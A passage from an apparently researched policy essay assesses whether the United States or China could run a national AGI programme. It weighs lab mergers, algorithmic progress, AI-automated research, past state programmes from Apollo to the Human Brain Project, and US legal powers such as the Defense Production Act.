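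Companies' secret methods usually come up in arguments about espionage, but they are also a reason to merge. Suppose each of five companies had found one method that the others lacked, and each method doubled efficiency. A company that learned the other four could in the best case become 16 times more efficient, a much bigger gain than from pooling chips. The real gain would be far smaller, because researchers take ideas with them when they change companies, and because two methods often remove the same waste. Since the companies don't publish their methods, outsiders can't tell how much they overlap.

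Other knowledge takes longer to share. A team that has done several large training runs learns to tell whether a sudden rise in the error comes from bad data, a faulty chip or a mistake in the code, and which small experiments predict what will happen in a large run. People pick this up by working together, and often can't write it down. It also belongs to the team as much as to its members, so a programme that took the ten best people from each of five laboratories would still lack the knowledge that comes from training models as a group.

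Their software would not be compatible either. Each company has written its own programs for preparing data, dividing a training run among thousands of chips and recovering from failures. Much of this software depends on the hardware. Google trains on chips it designed, while OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia's. The programme would have to choose one system and retrain the engineers who used the others, or keep several systems and give up on a single training run across all the chips.

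The nearest precedent is Google's merger of its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, announced in April 2023. Their first joint model, Gemini, came out only eight months later, so the merger didn't stop progress. But the laboratories had the same owner, had used the same chips for years, and had no security clearances to wait for. Five rivals under a new government agency would be unlikely to release a joint model any faster.

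### What a delay would cost

The effect of such a delay depends on how quickly algorithmic efficiency is improving. Published estimates range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things. Some are based on how much computing power a model needs to predict text equally well, and others on how much it needs to reach the same score on tests of ability, an approach that also counts gains from better training data and reinforcement learning. Whitfill and colleagues use 3.5-fold, which is near the bottom of the range.

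Pooling the chips of the five leading developers would give a programme about 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If efficiency triples every year, the companies' research would produce the same gain in about 14 months. If it grows sixtyfold, they would need less than four:

| Growth in efficiency per year | Gain in six months | Time to match a 3.5-fold gain in chips |
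|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7 times | 14 months |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 6.5 months |
| 60 times | 7.7 times | 3.7 months |

At the top of the range, a merger that stopped work on algorithms for four months would cancel the whole benefit of pooling, while at the bottom the programme could lose a year and still come out slightly ahead. This is one of the most important unknowns in judging whether consolidation would help, but it gets much less attention than the number of chips.

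The high estimates may be too high. Researchers need computing power to test new methods, so efficiency would probably not keep growing sixtyfold a year if the supply of chips stopped growing. Some improvements also help small models more than the largest ones. But even if the true rate were tenfold a year, a programme would have about six months to complete its merger before it was worse off than the companies would have been on their own.

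### Whether AI is replacing the scarce researchers

These obstacles would matter less if AI could do the research. An AI system would not need a security clearance or share options, and a government with the model's weights and enough chips could run thousands of copies. Anthropic and OpenAI both claim to be making progress towards such systems.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August, with people still supervising the work. Anthropic measured this itself, with its own models doing the rating, so the increase is more informative than the level. Taken at face value, the figure means people still led about three-quarters of the work. If AI did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 35% faster.

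Anthropic's prospectus makes similar claims. According to Mint, Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. More code doesn't mean proportionately more discoveries. The company's staff also grew more than fivefold during roughly the same period. Some of the new employees work in sales, but a company whose AI had already replaced its researchers would not need to compete so hard for people. Anthropic has yet to reach the goal of "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, which Zvi reads the prospectus as making the core of the business plan. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

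OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Such a system would save a programme's experts a great deal of time, but they would still have to decide what to investigate and notice when the answer was wrong.

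The best independent evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the original papers judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended in much the same way. Two papers are a very small sample, and both companies have released stronger models since. Even so, the results fit the companies' own figures, which also indicate that AI is replacing engineering labour much faster than it is replacing research judgement.

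With AI agents, a programme starting now could manage with fewer engineers than one starting in 2024, and its security officers would have fewer people to vet. It would depend even more on the few hundred researchers who choose the experiments, many of whom may be hard to recruit because they are foreign citizens or rich enough to retire. It would also need the agents, which belong to the AI companies. A programme that took over those companies, or compelled them to cooperate, would get the agents along with everything else. A new state laboratory that left the companies alone would have to rent agents from these competitors, which could keep the newest versions for their own research.

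## What earlier state programmes achieved

The Manhattan Project and Apollo achieved their goals, and supporters of a national AGI programme often cite them as proof that government funding can produce a breakthrough. Three later government-funded efforts did not reach their main goals: two large attempts at machine intelligence in the 1980s and an attempt to simulate the human brain in the 2010s. The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is how much scientists already knew when the funding began.

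### The Manhattan Project and Apollo in figures

The most convenient comparison comes from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, which Deborah Stine wrote for Congress in 2009:

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 1942–1946 (5 fiscal years) | 1960–1973 (14 fiscal years) |
| Approval to first success | 3.5 years | 8 years |
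| Total cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Total cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Peak yearly cost in 2008 dollars | about $9 billion | about $15 billion |
| Peak share of federal spending | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The peak yearly costs are estimates. NASA spent $3.0 billion on Apollo in fiscal 1966, or about $15 billion at the study's average conversion rate. The study gives no dollar figure for the Manhattan Project's peak, but 0.4% of American GDP in 1945 was about $0.9 billion, or $9 billion in 2008 dollars. The study names 1946 as the peak year, which is probably a mistake, because the two shares in the table imply the same dollar amount for fiscal 1945 but not for 1946, when total federal spending had fallen sharply.

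Berg and Ho put Apollo's peak at 0.8% of GDP, but that figure covers everything NASA did. According to the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*, NASA's budget was $5.25 billion in fiscal 1965, just under 0.8% of GDP. The usual figure for Apollo alone, 0.4%, is too low. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, found that the usual cost table leaves out ground facilities, civil servants' salaries and the tracking network. With these included, Apollo cost $25.8 billion in total. If spending in the peak year rises in the same proportion, Apollo's peak was a little over 0.5% of GDP, equivalent to about $160 billion a year today. The $244 billion a year that Berg and Ho assume would therefore pay for a programme half as large again as Apollo.

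The Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project both got their money early. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* notes that spending peaked three years before the first landing, and that most later NASA programmes fell behind schedule because they lacked such funding. The Manhattan Project's managers first expected to spend $148 million by 1944, but the project ended up costing 15 times that. Congressional leaders gave the War Department almost unlimited funds in February 1944 without knowing what it was building. If Congress had insisted on the original estimate, the project would have ended before it produced a bomb.

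### What scientists knew, and who did the work

Physicists had known about nuclear fission since the end of 1938, and by 1941 British scientists had calculated that a bomb small enough for an aircraft to carry could work. Enrico Fermi's team produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942. President Roosevelt gave final approval to build the bomb that same month.

Nobody knew the best way to make the explosive material for an atomic bomb, so the US Army paid for uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium plants at Hanford, Washington, at the same time. In mid-1944, scientists at Los Alamos found that plutonium from Hanford's reactors would go off too early in the gun-like weapon they had planned. They moved most of their effort to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides, and tested that design successfully a year later.

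The physics of a flight to the Moon was centuries old when Apollo began. NASA had been studying a crewed landing since 1959, so it could answer quickly when President Kennedy asked in April 1961 whether the United States could beat the Soviet Union there. But it lacked experience. When Kennedy proposed the landing to Congress that May, only one American had flown in space, for 15 minutes. NASA used the Gemini flights to learn how to bring two spacecraft together in orbit, and sent robots to map the lunar surface.

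Private companies did most of the work on both the Manhattan Project and Apollo. The chemical company DuPont built and ran Hanford, while Union Carbide and a Kodak subsidiary ran the main plants at Oak Ridge. North American Aviation built Apollo's command module and Grumman its lunar module. According to the online encyclopaedia Knowledge (XXG), NASA's workforce grew to 34,000 employees and 375,000 contractors. Both programmes therefore support the idea of a programme that works through companies. But the government set the goal, paid for everything and was the only customer. DuPont wasn't trying to build its own bomb, whereas today's AI companies were pursuing AGI before any government asked them to.

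Money alone doesn't explain why some programmes succeeded. Between 1975 and 1980 the United States spent an average of $7 billion a year, in 2008 dollars, on new energy technology. This matched Apollo's yearly average, yet most observers consider the energy programme's results much poorer than Apollo's. The Congressional Research Service points out that the energy programme had several, sometimes conflicting, goals, and that its products had to appeal to private buyers. Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to support projects that industry found too risky. It closed in 1986, after energy prices fell and the Reagan administration declined to support it.

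### Strategic Computing

From 1983 to 1993 the American defence research agency DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative, an attempt to achieve machine intelligence. The fullest history is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned the book, then withdrew its funding and never gave the historians complete access to its records. They relied on interviews and papers that former staff had kept at home.

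DARPA wanted computers that could see, hear, speak and think like a person. It organised its plan as a pyramid, with better chips and faster computers at the bottom, AI software above them and military applications at the top. The applications were a driverless vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for air force pilots and a battle-planning system for the navy. Much of the plan depended on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. DARPA hoped to develop a general-purpose expert system adaptable to all three uses.

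Researchers never managed to build one. Computer vision also fell short, because the software couldn't reliably combine millions of data points into a coherent picture. DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant, though the navy got two useful planning systems. Speech recognition did better than planned, and by 1989 one program could recognise a thousand-word vocabulary from any speaker with 94% accuracy. In 1990 a logistics program called DART helped move an American army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf, and its admirers claim this alone repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI during the initiative.

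Roland and Shiman conclude that the initiative failed "for want of connection", meaning that its parts never came together as a system. Some of the reasons were managerial. Robert Kahn, who conceived the plan, wanted to improve the basic technology and see what it made possible, while DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted to promise Congress specific machines. Both left in 1985, and Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme.

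Their comparison with Apollo suggests a more basic reason, which is that machine intelligence needed parts that nobody had invented, and "no rational plan can hope to connect them in advance." An Apollo spacecraft had more than seven million parts, but engineers either had them already or knew roughly how to make them. In *ARPA and SCI*, the reviewer Gwern similarly suspects that many of the goals were premature.

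DARPA also had access to a more promising method: neural networks, which are computer models loosely based on connections between brain cells. Roland and Shiman mention that a revival of interest in them influenced the initiative in the late 1980s but faded before the initiative ended. Today's language models are neural networks, but the computers of the time were far too slow to train anything like them, so backing neural networks would not have been enough.

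By the early 1990s DARPA had quietly replaced machine intelligence with a goal it could reach, faster computers for scientific calculation. Congress never asked what had happened to the original aim. In *Computer technology*, a review for Issues in Science and Technology, John Alic argues that calling the initiative a failure would be misleading because it mixed research with development and had few clear measures of success. He is right that it produced useful technology, but without such measures nobody can tell whether a programme has failed or when to stop it.

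Another reviewer, Bowen, notes in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web with almost no funding while DARPA was spending huge sums on AI. The web runs on the internet, which grew out of earlier DARPA research, so the example is weaker evidence against state funding than it may seem. It does show how hard it is to choose the right target, since one of the initiative's managers had decided to leave networking out.

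The initiative was also small, at $100 million a year, or about 0.002% of American GDP. Even by the lower estimate, Apollo's peak share was 200 times as large. The initiative's failure is good evidence that a modest programme cannot produce inventions on a schedule, but weaker evidence about what a programme the size of Apollo could have done.

### The Fifth Generation

Japan's trade and industry ministry ran its Fifth Generation computer project from 1982 to 1992, then gave it another year to finish. The project aimed to build computers that would draw conclusions from large stores of knowledge. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the project's budget at ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, and its staff at around 100 young engineers.

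The project committed to logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them. Many processors would do this reasoning at once. *Aim of the Project*, a summary by participants, says they made logic programming the core language of the whole system. Changing method later would have meant starting again with both hardware and software.

Engineers on Japan's Fifth Generation project built working prototypes that impressed some specialists. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the use of logic as a single framework for designing machines and software, and the large gains in speed from parallel processing. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought the most valuable part was the planning, which collected expert knowledge from around the world and passed it to Japanese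 industry. Watkins, drawing on a 1992 *New York Times* article that called the project Japan's lost generation, adds that it trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers.

Japan could have trained engineers and circulated a plan without attempting a new kind of computer. The project is usually thought to have disappointed because ordinary commercial computers improved so fast that special reasoning machines lost their advantage, and because few customers wanted to write software in the project's language. Roland and Shiman add that the American lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew during the decade.

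Japan's decision to start the Fifth Generation project made Americans fear they might fall behind, which helped persuade Congress to pay for Strategic Computing. Both governments were spending money on a goal that neither could reach. A Chinese or American AGI programme could provoke the same response today, but its existence would show only that officials believed AGI was near.

### The Human Brain Project

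In January 2013 the European Union chose the Human Brain Project as one of two "flagship" research efforts, each expected to receive about €1 billion over ten years. The project's founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that scientists could simulate a human brain in detail within a decade. The project was meant to gather brain data from many laboratories, build the simulation on supercomputers, and use it to study disease and design new kinds of computer.

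Neuroscientists had no complete map of the connections in a human brain, or even in a mouse's. They also disagreed about how much detail a useful simulation would need. In 2014 hundreds of them signed an open letter criticising the Human Brain Project's narrow approach and its management, and threatened to boycott it. After a mediation committee supported many of their complaints, the project removed Henry Markram from its leadership and concentrated on building tools for other researchers.

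The Human Brain Project had spent about €600 million by the time it ended in September 2023. It produced detailed brain atlases, experimental brain-inspired computers and a shared digital research service called EBRAINS, but it did not simulate a human brain. The European Union had committed to a goal that much of the field considered premature, and the goal changed only after critics protested publicly. Experts in a secret programme would find it much harder to do so.

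### How AGI compares with them

The five programmes differ on several points that could plausibly have affected their results:

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Strategic Computing | Fifth Generation | Human Brain Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled theory at the start | Mostly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Clear test of success | Explosion | Landing and safe return | For some parts | For some parts | No |
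| Urgency | World war | Cold War race | Military and industrial rivalry | Industrial rivalry | Low |
| Freedom to change method | High | High at first | High, but the goal changed too | Low | Low until 2015 |
| Private industry ahead | No | No | In some hardware, by the end | In general hardware, by the end | No |

AGI has no agreed roadmap, so in theoretical grounding it still resembles the three disappointing programmes, though less clearly than it did a few years ago. AI developers already have general-purpose models and a method that keeps improving them, while DARPA's planners had to hope for a general-purpose expert system. The narrower goal of automating software-based AI research is closer to the atomic bomb in 1942, when scientists had good reason to expect success but still had several large practical problems to solve.

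AGI also lacks a test as clear as an explosion or a landing, so it again resembles the three disappointing programmes. This matters to funders because, without a clear test, an agency can change what the money is for and keep spending it under the same budget heading, as DARPA did with Strategic Computing.

AGI looks more like Apollo in its urgency, since American politicians see a contest with China that they must not lose. Strong rhetoric doesn't guarantee generous funding, though. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) compares two American programmes with the same destination. Apollo cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to its first landing. Artemis, which began in 2017, is projected to cost roughly $105 billion by the equivalent stage, and Dreier likens its funding to "a casual stroll turned into a jog". Artemis hasn't been quick, even though NASA already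 knows that people can reach the Moon.

How easily an AGI programme could change method would depend on its design. It would resemble the Manhattan Project if it pursued several approaches at once. If it designed special chips for today's language models and a different kind of system then overtook those models, it would repeat the mistake of Japan's Fifth Generation project.

AGI differs most from the Manhattan Project and Apollo in how far ahead private industry is. No company was close to building a bomb or landing on the Moon, whereas AI companies are ahead of every government. According to TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026), AI spending over the past decade, most of it private, exceeds the inflation-adjusted cost of either programme. The closest match in the table is computer hardware in the 1980s, when ordinary commercial machines improved faster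 than state programmes could develop specialised ones. For example, one driverless vehicle that grew out of Strategic Computing eventually ran on a commercial laptop.

The Human Genome Project is a better example of a state competing with a company for the same goal. Levin and Maas put its cost at about $400 million a year in today's money over 13 years. In 1998, eight years after the project began, the company Celera announced that it would finish sequencing the genome sooner by using a faster but riskier method. The public project sped up, and the two announced draft sequences together in June 2000. This shows that a state programme can keep pace with a private rival, though this one had a head start and published its data, which Celera used. A national AGI programme would start behind companies that keep their best methods secret.

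### Why the examples give no success rate

Two of the five programmes reached their main goal, but this 40% success rate is a poor estimate of a new programme's chances. Even if the five were a random sample of all such programmes, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 5% to 85%. They are also far from a random sample. People remember the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they succeeded, while few people outside computing have heard of Strategic Computing. Many other disappointing programmes have probably left little record.

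Each famous success had a rival that failed. Germany's wartime nuclear project never got a reactor working. The Soviet Union's N1 rocket, built to put cosmonauts on the Moon, failed on all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972. Both countries had excellent scientists, the same physics as the Americans, and goals that were just as easy to recognise. Settled theory and a clear test may be necessary for success, but they don't guarantee it. Germany gave its project far less money than the United States did, and the Soviet Moon effort suffered from rivalry between design bureaus and too little ground testing.

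The comparison is also weak because anyone who picks five points after learning how the programmes ended can make them fit the results. A fairer test would start by using old budgets, instead of histories, to list every large state technology programme. Researchers who did not know the outcomes would then score each one using only what people knew when it began.

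## What the United States government can do and has done

Congress funded the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and no company was ahead of either. An American AGI programme would need both funding and power over companies that already have the chips, models and staff. Existing law gives the president strong powers over chips, weaker ones over models, and almost none over researchers. In 2026 the government used or threatened to use several of these powers, mainly to influence who could use finished models and for what.

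### Orders under the Defense Production Act

Of existing laws, the Defense Production Act comes closest to providing a legal basis for a national programme. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that agencies regularly issue priority orders under the Act for things companies already sell, including software, and that their legality is well established. The president's powers to compel contracts and allocate resources are less tested. The government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War but has barely used it since.

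Lawyers disagree about whether the Defense Production Act can compel a company to supply something it doesn't already make. Some federal agencies think it can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to grant that power. The regulations let a company refuse an order for an item it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The Supreme Court has become sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers based on ambiguous laws.

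Because of this dispute, a government could more easily take chips than order AGI. Chips and data centres already exist, so assigning them to one training run would be like rationing copper, while an order to build AGI would demand something no company sells. To take the chips, the president would still have to meet three conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), he must find that a material is scarce, that it is essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise get enough without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Scarcity would be easy to show while manufacturers cannot meet demand. It might be harder to convince a court that national defence required a race to AGI.

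Under the Act, the government could order a cloud company to run the programme's software in its data centres. The Act protects companies from damages claims when they break other contracts to comply with an order, so the company could cut off its customers without having to compensate them. But the Act excludes employment contracts, so the government couldn't use it to order researchers to write the software.

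Most of these powers are also temporary. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two lapses in the past 40 years, one in late 2025. The powers were due to expire again on 30 September 2026. Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft of the stopgap budget, moved the date to 11 December, ten weeks later. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew the Act until 2031 but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. Since the president declares national emergencies, that limit might not stop a president determined to issue such orders.

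### The dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Defense Department came close to testing these powers on a frontier developer. Anthropic's contract with the department barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow any lawful use. The American Security Project put the value of Anthropic's contract at $200 million, about as much as OpenAI expected to spend on computing every day and a half in 2026. Threatening to cancel it would give the department little leverage over a company that spends on that scale.

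Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that on 24 February officials gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept their terms. Otherwise, they might declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to take its software without the company's consent.

One of the two possible orders Rozenshtein considers would have demanded Claude without the contract's restrictions. The department could have argued that this was the same product on different terms. Anthropic could have answered that the restrictions were part of the service and that it did not sell an unrestricted version to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks neither side was certain to win, but that the Act's broad wording on allocation arguably favoured the government.

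An order to retrain Claude without its built-in safeguards would look much more like a demand for a new product than for an existing one. It might also violate the company's right to free speech, if courts regard training decisions as expression. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and one judge refused to order it because Congress had chosen not to grant that power. The government would have a better case against an AI company under the Defense Production Act, which is a stronger law than the one the FBI relied on. An order to train a new and much more capable model would raise the same difficulty as an order to retrain Claude.

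The law firm commentators Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) call the threat probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history. The government didn't carry it out. Lawfare reports that by the Friday it had apparently dropped the idea and chosen instead to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ban its products across the government. The article argues that the designation went beyond what the law allows. Rozenshtein also notes that it is hard to call a company a supply-chain risk while claiming that national defence depends on its product.

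Legal uncertainty can still help the government, because a company may give in rather than find out what a court would decide. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the department's terms already, but they had agreed to sell existing models with fewer restrictions, which is a much smaller concession than handing over their chips. The ban on Anthropic also left the government with fewer frontier models to use, whereas a national programme would need as many as it could get.

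### Export controls

Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company gives certain technology to foreigners, including foreign employees in the United States. In June 2026 they briefly forced Anthropic to disable two models, including Claude Fable 5. A rule aimed only at foreigners can also affect American customers, because a company that can't reliably tell which users are foreign may have to switch a model off for everyone.

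Export controls are legally difficult to apply to remote use of a model, because the user receives only its answers while the weights stay on the company's server. In the past, the Commerce Department treated remote use of a computer as a service, not an export of the computer. The controls could also be challenged on free speech grounds. In 2000 a federal appeals court held, in a case about encryption exports, that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but whether it protects model weights is unsettled.

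Export controls would help a national programme mainly by keeping chips in the country and models away from rivals. They could also free some chips for training by cutting off foreign customers, though the companies would lose the revenue. The government couldn't use them to make a company build anything.

### Public stakes in AI companies

Public ownership of AI companies became a political issue in 2026. OpenAI offered the government a 5% stake, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed public ownership of half of each large AI company, and some proposals went as far as outright nationalisation. Opponents included David Sacks and Adam Thierer.

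The government has already bought shares under the Defense Production Act. In July 2025 the mining company MP Materials announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, making the department its largest shareholder. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act lets the president "make provision" for financial incentives but doesn't explicitly mention buying shares. The House bill would settle the question by allowing purchases under the Act only if the government's stake stayed below 15% and the company couldn't raise the money privately on reasonable terms. Frontier developers can raise private money easily, so the bill would rule out buying shares in them under the Act, though it might not prevent a gift like the one OpenAI offered.

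Buying control of even one leading AI company would be expensive. Press reports have suggested that Anthropic could be worth $1.5 trillion when it sells shares to the public. At that valuation, half of the company would cost $750 billion, about as much as three years of a programme funded at Apollo's peak share of GDP.

The government would still have to pay for the companies if it seized them, because the Constitution requires compensation for private property taken for public use. The president probably couldn't order the seizure alone. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress.

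Small stakes would cost much less, but a 5% stake in OpenAI wouldn't let officials decide what the company trains. Owning half of every large AI company might let the government vote for a merger, if competition law allowed one, but the government or the merged company would still have to persuade staff to stay.

### Pooling by agreement

The Defense Production Act also lets competitors work together for national defence under voluntary agreements, with some protection from competition law. In June 2026 President Trump used this provision for munitions makers. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* says this lets them collaborate in ways that might otherwise count as anti-competitive. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the section containing this power among the few that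 never expire.

Frontier developers could use an agreement like the munitions agreement to share chips or research methods, or to slow down together. One advantage for a national programme is that the companies' leaders and staff would stay in place. But the munitions agreement took nine months to arrange, and according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*, it is meant to get companies to discuss supply-chain problems, which is far less than merging their main work. A company that thought it was winning would have little reason to join unless the government offered it something valuable or threatened it with an allocation order.

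### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, the government's largest AI project of its own, aims to use AI in science. The president's order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), calls for an effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, but it does not mention AGI. It directs the energy secretary to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and robotic equipment in one platform. Scientists would use it to train models for particular sciences and to run AI agents that test hypotheses. The secretary also had to list at least 20 problems for the mission to work on, in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors. The Department of Energy (2025) says the goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

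The order provides no money, because a president can't appropriate it, and it states seven times that its provisions are subject to available appropriations. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million of investment in the mission. That is about 0.1% of what a programme would spend in a year if it matched Apollo's peak share of GDP.

The computers are more substantial. In October 2025, the department, Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle announced Solstice, which is to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That equals roughly 230,000 H100s, or about an eighth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Solstice could train a serious model, but a programme relying on it would start far behind the companies and would have to take it away from the scientists it was built for.

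In December 2025 the department announced collaboration agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The agreements give its scientists access to the companies' tools and expertise, but they don't let the department direct the companies' training runs or research staff.

Success at Genesis would be weak evidence of progress towards AGI, because a model that found a better battery material would count as a success even if it could do nothing else. The order gave the secretary until late August 2026 to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem. It also required a first annual report by 24 November, covering scientific results, shared computers and partnerships. The report goes to the president, and the order doesn't require anyone to publish it.

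Genesis could still help a later programme. The department is learning to run large AI computers securely, and the order requires it to set rules for vetting users, sharing models and deciding who owns inventions made with companies. An AGI programme would need that experience and those rules, and negotiating the rules from scratch could take months.

### The accord and the task force

At the end of September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, they agreed to try to stop their AI systems from hacking others and to work with independent auditors, who would check whether the systems behave as their designers intend. The accord is voluntary, and Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes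 it as effectively letting the industry police itself. Auditors could tell the government more about how well the companies control their models, but the companies keep their chips, staff and research plans.

Despite its name, the accord isn't specifically about AI that far surpasses people. On 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in many official documents. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) notes that the new term doesn't set a technical standard. An official who promises American leadership in "super intelligence" may mean AI in general.

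On 4 October, the president announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former financial regulator. The other members named at the launch were the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. None of them came from the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories and Genesis. Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high." But Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the force will not be a research laboratory. It will coordinate agencies, consult outside groups and report on AI's risks, its opportunities and the government's role.

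The 120-day deadline for that report falls on 1 February 2027. STL.News says the force will also look at how the government could respond better to AI incidents under its existing powers. That could lead to more intervention in companies' work without any new law, but it would not give the government a laboratory or a budget to train models.

### What a programme would still need

By Berg and Ho's test, none of these steps is a national AGI programme. The government started Genesis, but Genesis combines mostly public resources and spends very little. The export controls and the ban on Anthropic affected what companies could do with particular models. They show that officials can interrupt a company's business within days, but not that they can manage frontier research. No company's chips or researchers moved into a government project, and the congressional commission's 2024 recommendation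 has not led to one.

The president could probably begin to pool chips under existing law, but would soon need Congress to fund the work. The Defense Department requested $30.4 billion in Defense Production Act funding for fiscal 2027, about an eighth of the Apollo-sized budget, and much of it was for chemicals, minerals and munitions. Presidents often waive the Act's spending conditions, as Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) shows for oil production, but a waiver doesn't provide any money.

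The Act also reserves financial support for businesses in the United States and Canada, and in some circumstances Britain and Australia. The government could therefore help pay for a new factory in Arizona, but it couldn't use these funds to expand the Taiwanese packaging plants and South Korean memory factories that limit the supply of chips. The House bill would allow support in more allied countries, but only for minerals.

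Congress could solve most of these problems with a new law. It could fund the programme for several years, lift the limits on pay, authorise a merger and decide how to compensate shareholders. It did something similar in 1946, when it created the Atomic Energy Commission to take over the Manhattan Project's plants and own the country's nuclear material.

A new law of that kind looked unlikely in late 2026. On 2 September the president signed a stopgap budget (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026) that funded the government only until 11 December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A* explains that the budget barred the Defense Department from using the money to start new programmes or sign multiyear contracts, unless the law made an exception. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) reports that by the end of October the House had passed three of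 the 12 regular spending bills and the Senate none. AI was among the unresolved issues in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed for 65 years in a row. That bill could authorise a programme, but a separate spending law would have to fund it.

Congress also hesitated that year to approve $350 billion of extra defence money that the administration wanted. Senior Republicans doubted that they could pass the necessary bill, even though the United States was at war with Iran and running short of some missiles. The sum was considerably more than an Apollo-sized programme would cost in a year.

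In September, senators from both parties agreed on a bill that would help companies as well as a national programme. It would limit the most detailed environmental reviews to two years, leave opponents 150 days to challenge a permit in court, and give federal regulators more power over transmission lines between states. But even a two-year review is long for a programme meant to reach AGI before companies do.

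If the Super Intelligence Force recommended a national programme in February 2027, the next regular budget would not begin until that October. Starting sooner would require a newly elected Congress to approve emergency funding, or the president to use money that could legally be diverted from other uses.

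## Whether China or a middle power could do it

Outside the United States, only China has companies close to the frontier. The Chinese government has more direct power over companies than the American government does, so it could probably order a merger faster. It is less clear whether it wants a merger or has enough chips to make one worthwhile. Middle powers have substantial resources but no developer that matches the leading American or Chinese companies, so they would have to build one first.

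### What China's plans say about AGI

China's cabinet, the State Council, published the country's main AI strategy in 2017. According to the OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*, the goals were to match competitors by 2020, lead the world in some fields by 2025 and become the primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) points out that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the state set any targets.

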